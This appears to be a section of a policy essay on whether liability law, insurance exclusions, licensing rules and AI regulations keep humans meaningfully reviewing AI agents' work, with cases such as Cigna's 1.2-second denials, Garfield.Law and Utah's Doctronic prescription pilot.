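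The negligence columns leave out the employee's own slips. The firm often has to pay for those too, so its real position lies between negligence and strict liability.

If the agent's mistakes become ten times rarer, the expected harm without review falls to $9. Reading the plan still costs $15 but now prevents only $6 of harm, so the firm has no reason to continue under either negligence or strict liability. If a court treats a signature as care, however, signing would still save the firm $7 a return. A court that accepts token signatures can therefore keep a human in place long after real review costs more than the harm it prevents.

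### Blame without the power to prevent harm

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US crash investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, but Uber had given her the job of watching a system that usually worked, which people do badly.

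Htin also cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Everyone followed it towards a blocked exit, although it had malfunctioned earlier and a marked exit was available. Htin argues that a law requiring people to supervise such systems reliably makes them liable for failing at something they cannot do. In some cases no amount of effort would be enough. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor who looks at the same image cannot verify the result. The burden of checking, B, is then practically infinite, so nobody is at fault under the negligence formula.

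A reviewer's power depends on what her answer can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the human as an "oracle" that a computer program consults. It counts a consultation as real only if different answers can lead the program to different results, not counting stopping it. Someone who can only stop the program is a trivial monitor, the weakest position, however often the program consults her. An employee who approves every command but cannot change any of them is therefore a trivial monitor. In an endpoint action, the person makes one real choice that finishes the job, such as picking one of several routes that a navigation program has worked out. In an involved interaction, the person and the program pass the work back and forth, as when an employee corrects the plan and later a sample calculation.

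Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential to make a system safe, though it also makes the outcome harder to predict. They also argue that the easier such a system is to explain, the harder it is to assign legal responsibility, and vice versa. Their argument is about how these systems are structured, so it isn't evidence of how often reviewers use the power they have.

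The reply to Elish is that someone has to be responsible, and a company that pays for failures will fund review that prevents them. Htin partly agrees and wants courts to find a company negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around human limits. For instance, a judge might have to enter her own reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score, and hospital staff might practise on cases where the AI is wrong. After an unexplained accident, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard.

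The reply works when the company bears the cost. The firm, rather than the employee who approved the wrong tax return, would usually have to pay the client, so it has a reason to give her time to read. Criminal charges, professional discipline and dismissal fall on her and harm the firm much less. If those are the main consequences of a failure, the firm can benefit from employing a low-paid signatory. The developer's defence in Htin's scheme has a related weakness, because a company can document that it followed a standard without showing that its reviewers caught anything.

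### Rulings and statutes since 2024

Courts have often held companies responsible for what their AI systems said or did to people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's rules did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

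The ruling gives companies little reason to put people back into customer service. If one chatbot answer in 10,000 led to such an award, the damages would average about 6.5 cents an answer. Having a person check each answer would cost more than that, so a company would do better to improve the chatbot or narrow the questions it answers.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a maker of recruitment software, alleging that it discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it the decision to reject applicants. The case was still pending in March 2026. If the theory succeeds, software companies will have a reason to leave such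 decisions to their customers' staff, at least formally.

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that an algorithm in effect decided when a health insurer stopped paying for patients' nursing care, although the insurer's documents had promised that doctors and clinical staff would decide. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let a claim for breach of contract go ahead. This claim is more promising than most liability law as a way to get real human review, because the plaintiffs can demand evidence of what the staff did. Neither this ruling nor the 2024 ruling against Workday decided whether the company involved had done wrong.

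In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. The journalist who received the answer doubted it, checked it and never published it. The court pointed to OpenAI's warnings about errors, among other reasons. Developers can therefore lower their risk by telling users to check, whether or not most users do. Judges who penalise lawyers for citations that an AI invented also place the duty to check on the user.

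Juries can divide blame between a human operator and the company that made the automated system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had bent down to look for his phone. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The presence of a distractible driver therefore reduced Tesla's share of the fault but did not eliminate it.

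Legislators have mostly tried to rule out excuses. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care. According to Htin, Texas has given developers a defence if they comply with a nationally recognised risk framework, which makes documentation valuable whatever a human reviewer does.

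The European Union has gone further for injuries and damaged property. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a victim would face excessive difficulty in proving how a complex AI system caused the harm, Htin explains, courts can presume the causal link, and the developer has to disprove it. The developer also can't pay the victim less because a third party, such as a careless reviewer at another company, contributed to the harm. This removes much of the legal advantage of an approval button, though the developer can still try to recover money from the reviewer's employer.

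The directive would not help the tax client, because it does not cover purely financial losses. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside product liability, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. National laws on negligence and contract therefore still govern most mistakes that office agents are likely to make.

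### What insurers have stopped covering

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nothing in them mentioned AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover, much as they ended silent cover for hacking losses over the past two decades. Insurers worry that a single fault can repeat many times. For example, a badly adjusted inspection system on a production line can pass thousands of defective units before anyone notices, and each unit can lead to a claim.

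Most US general liability policies are based on standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property, or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel in an advertisement. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management reports Verisk's paraphrase of them.

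| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including computer code. A large language model that writes a payroll program clearly fits this definition.

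The amount of work the AI did makes no difference to whether a contractor loses cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, quotes Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, who warned that a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that project. CG 40 47 also has no exception for work that a person reviewed, so a builder who checks every line of an AI estimate loses the same cover as one who lets an agent run the whole job.

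The ISO forms would not affect the tax firm much, because a general liability policy rarely pays for bad financial advice. The firm relies on errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O policies, directors' and officers' policies, and policies for people who manage other people's money, such as pension trustees. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* reports that the exclusion bars coverage for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, and defines AI broadly enough to include software that companies used long before chatbots.

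Berkley's exclusion reportedly also applies to a policyholder's procedures for using AI and to its failure to notice that content came from a third party's AI. Human review therefore does not restore cover, and a failed review may fall within the exclusion. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply with a costly typo. The person who failed to proofread would normally be at fault, but an insurer could still deny cover under an overbroad AI exclusion.

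An exclusion moves the loss to the company but does not require anyone to check anything. The company can add a reviewer, buy a better agent, block risky actions, stop using AI or accept the risk. The exclusion gives it a reason to check more often only if it knows it has lost the cover. Erin Kenneally, interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says many companies do not know. Her own company sells evidence that helps insurers price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

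Insurers have prepared to use AI exclusions. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and Berkley among the insurers that had filed by April.

That headline describes filings as if they were policies. An insurer files a form with a state regulator to get permission to use it, and the same form can produce a record in every state. The 2,369 records average fewer than 50 per state. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains to insurance agents that an insurer may keep an approved exclusion in reserve and apply it only to risky customers. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting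 them. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies, but nobody has published the share of companies whose policies include it.

Courts may also read the exclusions narrowly. Policyholder Pulse, which gives the policyholders' side, points out that judges tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion against the insurer. An insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. Judges also resist exclusions that would leave a policy almost worthless, as an exclusion for anything connected to AI could once most businesses use AI in most of their work. According to Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes and is quoted in Carrier Management, no leading case has yet settled how courts will interpret the wording.

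### Policies that do cover agents

Some insurers, by contrast, cover AI risks. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as sellers of cover for AI-specific risks, such as false output or a model that performs worse than promised. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, launched a separate liability policy for AI agents in November 2026. In *The Sound Approach to AI Risk Insurance*, Cowbell also advertises that its broader cyber policy covers a company whose own agent accidentally wipes a database. A human check after the wipe would not help, as with the deleted payslips.

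The newest sellers of AI coverage use software or certification where they might have required a human reviewer. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company bases its insurance on AIUC-1, its own safety standard for agents, according to Fortune (2025). An insurer that can automatically stop a bad payment has less need to ask whether an employee reviewed it.

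Insurers seldom publish the full wording of such policies, so the best evidence about human review comes from what they ask applicants. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that insurers look for audit trails and for a person who can override a model's decision if it drifts from its purpose. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market* (2025) announced guidance for insurers of lawyers, accountants and architects, with sample questions about AI. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, write that insurers now use questionnaires to ask about staff training and procedures for keeping a human in the loop. Applicants who give good answers can get better prices and terms.

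A person who can override a decision is at most a trivial monitor unless she can also change what the agent does next. The most specific description of human review concerns design firms and comes from WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, which is weak evidence because it is a press release. It lists specifications that a licensed engineer has reviewed, revised and sealed among the uses that should stay covered, and predicts disputes over designs that a firm passed on with minimal review. The engineer applies the seal at the end of the work, although a real revision can still change that work. The release does not describe a policy that pays only if somebody approved the agent's plan.

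Under some professional insurance, a firm can have a better claim when a person makes a mistake than when an AI agent makes one alone. According to Francis-Pike and colleagues, the Lloyd's report says that an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to spot an AI error, but not a fault in the firm's own systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly says that liability policies written with a human decision-maker in mind may not clearly cover an agent that acts without human input at the time of the error.

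The tax firm could therefore have a reason to keep an employee in the process even if she caught no errors. She would be another kind of crumple zone, because her mistake would let the firm collect on its insurance. Berkley's wording gives the firm no such reason. But a firm with the older kind of policy would take a risk by relying on a token signature, because the insurer may have asked about its review process before agreeing to cover it.

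### Insurers as private regulators

Liability insurers could regulate safety as well as pay claims. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argued that insurers often do this well, sometimes better than governments. Insurers collect accident data, charge careful customers less, refuse to cover bad risks, inspect premises and teach customers how to avoid losses. Competition gives them a reason to find precautions that are worth their cost.

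Their argument implies that the tax firm's insurer would have a reason to offer a discount for plan review. An insurer that covers the whole expected harm would pay out an average of $90 a return if nobody reviewed anything and $30 if an employee read each plan. The review costs the firm $15 a return, so both would gain from any discount between $15 and $60.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, were more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argued that insurers often lack good information about which precautions work and have little incentive to find out. An insurer that pays for the research cannot easily stop competitors from copying the results, and a customer it has made safer can switch to another insurer. Their doubts apply strongly to the $60 discount. If the insurer cannot tell a $15 review from a $2 signature, firms that merely sign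 will collect the discount too, and the insurer will have to withdraw it.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence for each side. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised prices and began demanding precautions such as multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many companies adopted it to get or keep cover. Insurers could also enforce the demand. In 2022, Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company, after a ransomware attack on the company. International Control Services had stated that it used multi-factor login, but Travelers alleged that the login protected only the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

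The effect on losses was smaller than the demand might suggest. In a 2023 study, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their claims and found that multi-factor login helped only when a company used it for all remote access, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data. Even then, companies were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Better-run companies may also have had fewer attacks for other reasons. An insurer that accepted a "yes" on the form without asking how widely the company used multi-factor login would have gained very little.

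Human review is harder to verify than a login setting. Software can record that a manager opened a plan for four minutes and approved it, but not whether she thought about inherited shares. An insurer could learn more by occasionally planting wrong plans and counting how many the reviewer catches. According to Big "I", specialists at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, expect some future exclusions to exempt AI use that a company discloses and an insurer can audit. Such exemptions would favour controls that leave a clear record, including automatic limits, over a reviewer's judgment.

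Existing conditions in cyber insurance will not fill the gap. Hinton reports Kenneally's figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Even if that figure is too high, multi-factor login cannot stop an authorised agent from making a mistake about tax law.

Repeated errors give insurers a better reason to care about plans. If the agent mishandles inherited shares for 1,000 clients with the same gain, the claims come to $4.5 million. An employee could prevent all of them by reading the clients' shared plan once. Approving the returns one at a time would cost much more and make inattention more likely. An insurer worried about many identical claims should therefore value one careful check of a shared plan at far more than the average loss on a single return. That would support a middle level with very few people in it.

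An insurer that requires plan review may lose customers to a competitor that charges a little more but does not require it, and McMullin expects some insurers to price AI risk instead of excluding it. Exclusions spread more easily than review requirements because insurers can copy the same ISO wording. Seven insurers account for more than 60% of the generative AI filings that Insuraviews examined from early 2026. A shared exclusion could raise the cost of mistakes for many competing businesses at once, but each would still decide whether a person, a better agent or an automatic limit was the cheapest way to avoid them.

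## Licences and regulations that require a human decision

Licensing laws and some newer AI laws forbid a company to act until a person has approved the action. Lawmakers can specify who that person must be, what she must be able to do, and how much work an AI may do before she has to approve again. Only a limit on the amount of work would hold delegation at a particular level. Most laws set no such limit, perhaps because it is much easier to check that a form has a name on it than to check how much work an AI did between approvals.

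### What five laws require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority they need.

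Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no general rule for how often a person must check a system's decisions. A trained overseer could arguably comply without opening a single file while a system rejected 10,000 job applicants, as long as she was able to step in. The exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it, although the EU or a member state can relax this for police and border work.

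These duties were to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments postponing them came into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

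The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 bars companies from letting a machine alone make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Regulators' guidance says a token review is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, but the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not include that change.

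Britain has already loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies automate most serious decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, object and ask for a human review. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. So in most cases, a person has to review a decision only if someone objects. If one applicant in 50 does, the company needs about a fiftieth as many reviewers as it would to check every decision.

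Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may let software approve a treatment by itself, but only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment.

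Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may let software draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it, but the software may not conduct therapy with the client. This is the only one of the five laws that mentions approving a plan, but it rules out a middle level of delegation, in which the AI would carry out the plan after a human approved it.

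| Law | Who must decide | Most the AI may do between human decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A trained overseer | No limit, except for biometric matches | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone able to change the result | One serious decision, with exceptions | In force |
| UK Act of 2025 | Someone able to change the result, usually on request | No limit for most decisions until somebody objects | In force since February 2026 |
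| California SB 1120 | A doctor or other competent licensed professional | Any number of approvals, but no denials | In force since January 2025 |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed therapist | One draft plan, and no therapy | In force since August 2025 |

Where these laws limit delegation, they apply the limit to each person's case. This makes the limit more durable than a firm's own choice of how often a human checks the AI's work. A firm could check less often as the AI improves, but each denial would still need a human decision. However, none of the five laws sets a minimum time for that decision, so a company under cost pressure can still have a human sign every one while giving each less thought.

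### 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna had done roughly this. Its software compared each bill with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the bill did not match the list, the software passed it to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said he could sign off 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

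Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete, that the software was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit about the system continue.

At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, that is $15,000, or 5 cents a denial. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million, or $12.50 a denial. An insurer that paid for five-minute reviews would save money by approving any claim below $12.50, so the cost of review would protect some patients, but at 5 cents a denial it gives them almost no protection.

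California and many other states already required a doctor to make such denials, so a rule about who signs did not prevent the problem. SB 1120 spells out what the doctor must consider, but someone still has to ask for the log of how long she spent on each case. A log showing 1.2 seconds per case would be strong evidence that she had considered nothing.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Polish civil-liberties group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons for not changing it included lack of time and fear of trouble with their supervisors, so the rate was low not only because the software sorted people well. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

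### Whether people can do the job the law gives them

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that law often either pushes humans out of a process or keeps them in it without preparing them for the work. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who worry that an algorithm lacks judgment add a person and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But the person may be slow and bored, and may defer to the machine.

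The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 encourages developers to keep a human involved by exempting some medical software from federal device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for its advice. A developer can therefore avoid that regulation by showing the software's reasoning to a doctor, even if the doctor has no time to read it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price also point out that humans in a loop do different jobs. They may be there to catch errors, take over when the machine breaks, explain a decision, accept responsibility for it, slow things down, or hear people who deserve to be heard by a human. If a law requires "human oversight" without naming the job, nobody can test whether the human can do it. A judge who listens to a prisoner before denying parole may serve a purpose even if she never overrules the algorithm, but that defence would not work for a doctor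 whose job was to catch wrong denials.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies rely on. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and some add errors or biases by overriding it. Worse, Green argues, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm and blame the staff later. Before using an algorithm, he would require an agency to show that it is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works in tests, and then to get public approval.

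The AI Act partly addresses both criticisms, since it requires competence, training and authority and explicitly mentions over-reliance. Training alone is a weak answer to Green, because people can know that they tend to trust a machine and still do it. Authority and time would have helped the Polish clerks more than training, but the Act lets the organisation decide how much time to allow.

Lawmakers can regulate how much time people spend on each decision. In 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that staff at some American laboratories were rushing through cervical smears, and that some were paid by the slide. Congress passed a law the next year, and under the resulting rules a technologist may examine at most 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each. The laboratory must also recheck at least 10% of the cases its technologists judge normal. When software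 later began choosing which parts of a slide to show, regulators let technologists who looked only at those parts count the slide as half, so they could examine up to 200 a day.

A similar cap for Cigna's doctors would have been easy to write. But regulators relaxed even the slide limit once the technology improved.

### Garfield AI

Professions usually admit AI by keeping a licensed person responsible and letting that person check less as the AI's record builds. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law. Garfield's software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, up to the trial. Law Gazette described the firm as a five-employee start-up founded by a City lawyer and a quantum physicist.

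The client and Philip Young, the founder with legal training, both check the work. The client must approve each step, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. She knows whether her customer paid the invoice, but she probably can't tell whether a claim form is legally sound. Young planned to read every document at first, then move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Irish Legal News' *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator* reports that named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces and that the firm must carry insurance. The software also cannot propose case law, where language models are prone to invent citations.

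When Young moves to sampling, the client, who has no law degree, will still approve every step and so will stay closer to the work than he does. The SRA announced no error rate at which he could stop reading everything, and relied on his liability and professional duties to make him careful. This may be enough in a small firm whose founder reads the documents himself and could lose his licence, but it would be a weaker safeguard in a large firm where one solicitor was responsible for thousands of claims.

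The SRA's chief executive predicted that Garfield would be the first of many AI-driven firms. *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, welcomed the authorisation but stressed safeguards and solicitors' continuing accountability. Neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have published how often Young's checks changed a document, which would show whether his reading mattered.

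### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to waive state rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The service started in January 2026 and covered 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's AI is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

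The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state kept patients' right to sue but agreed not to enforce some licensing rules. A renewal decided by the AI can still name a doctor as the prescriber even if she was not required to examine the case, and the state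 will not, for example, discipline her merely for being named if she had no contact with the patient.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the programme. They wrote that every refill calls for clinical judgment and that they had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The state refused the next day, and the board could not insist because its role is only advisory. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every decision. That was a fair answer in April, but it will no longer apply when the second phase begins.

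Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI approved 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor accepted 91% of the approvals and wanted more information on the other six or seven. A second doctor thought most of those were fine as they were, which left about two that neither doctor accepted. Doctors considered nearly nine of the 28 referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more.

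The reviewers held up several renewals in every hundred rather than signing them all, although their colleagues often disagreed with them. They worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. In the third phase, at least 90% of renewals, including most of the doubtful ones, will reach patients without any review by a doctor.

The 250-patient threshold is also a weak test for rare harm. If doctors found no serious mistake in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. A mistake that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing in those cases. A clean record that also covered the 1,000 later reviews would lower the upper limit to about 0.24%. That estimate depends on how the second phase is run, which Fierce Healthcare describes as a 10% sample, although the agreement requires a review of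 every renewal.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists matching doctors' decisions as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. The Utah Department of Commerce was stricter with Legion Health, a second company, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. It required 98% and then 99% agreement with doctors before review could be loosened. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of both thresholds, as would the 97% of its approvals that at least one of two doctors accepted.

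About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. By then the state had set up a working group with the medical board, and it has also removed one drug from the list. Full review has lasted longer than the company hoped, so the licensing dispute may have slowed the handover.

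Newer pilots delegate more to AI from the start. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a trial in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the trial's schedule.

| | Doctor reviews before release | Doctor reviews all afterwards | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
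| Nolla, first acne prescriptions | 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | A sample each week |

Acne creams are safer than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, which includes blood thinners, so a shorter trial may be reasonable. But the AI now chooses the treatment, and 100 cases without a serious mistake would only show that such mistakes occur less than about 3% of the time. Utah has roughly 40 more proposals to consider, according to *Healthcare AI*, slides the state prepared for the medical board. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

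Utah's ordinary licensing law kept humans involved at a fine level by requiring them to approve each prescription. The pilots set out the conditions for dropping that requirement. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to report the results that triggered each change of phase and lets them request a permanent change in the law. People will still choose which drugs qualify and when the AI must call a doctor, and Nolla's system can select only from treatments approved in advance. These decisions resemble approving a plan, but people make them once for all patients and then check samples. Because no doctor approves a plan for the individual patient, licensing here does not keep humans at a middle level. It governs how a profession skips that level and moves from signing every case to supervising a system.

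### Who gains from the rule

Licensed professions have a financial interest in rules that require their signature. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that 29% of American workers needed a licence for their job, and that having one was associated with about 18% higher pay. Professionals also often sit on the boards that decide who is breaking the rules. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of dentists, ordered non-dentists, who charged less, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not automatically immune from competition law.

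The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and the Illinois social workers' association backed that state's therapy law. All 11 signatories of the Utah board's letter were doctors or physician assistants. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. Because this opposition comes from the professions themselves, it is weak evidence of how much harm the AI would do. They may still be right about the danger, and doctors know better than most people how a routine refill can go wrong.

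There is also strong pressure to loosen these requirements. Utah's officials hope that automated refills will help rural patients who struggle to see a doctor, and Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services. One model in Utah's slides would treat an AI somewhat like a young doctor, with a federal evaluation followed by a "digital residency" that the state monitors. Under such a system, a licence would allow an AI to make decisions that used to require a licensed human.

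Federal law may still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's software may count as a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

In Europe, the same arguments about cost and competitiveness have so far led mostly to delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act too demanding and the amendments largely cosmetic. The amendments also banned more uses and expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that expects another postponement before December 2027 has little reason to hire and train overseers now.

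Professions may defend signature requirements more firmly than they defend careful review before signing. A rule that a doctor must sign protects demand for doctors, while a cap on how many cases she may sign in an hour limits what she can earn. Oskowitz imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients while AI does the routine work, and some doctors would profit from that. The two-pilot rule for airlines at least requires two people in the cockpit for each flight, but a doctor can sign any number of prescriptions.

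## Experiments and surveys on trust and human checking

Even where no law requires a person to approve an AI's work, distrust may keep people involved. A payroll manager who has seen an AI agent get a payslip wrong may refuse to let it work alone again, whatever the savings. Experiments show that people do distrust AI in this way but are fairly easy to reassure. Other experiments show that people who check an AI's work often miss serious errors.

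### Losing faith in an algorithm

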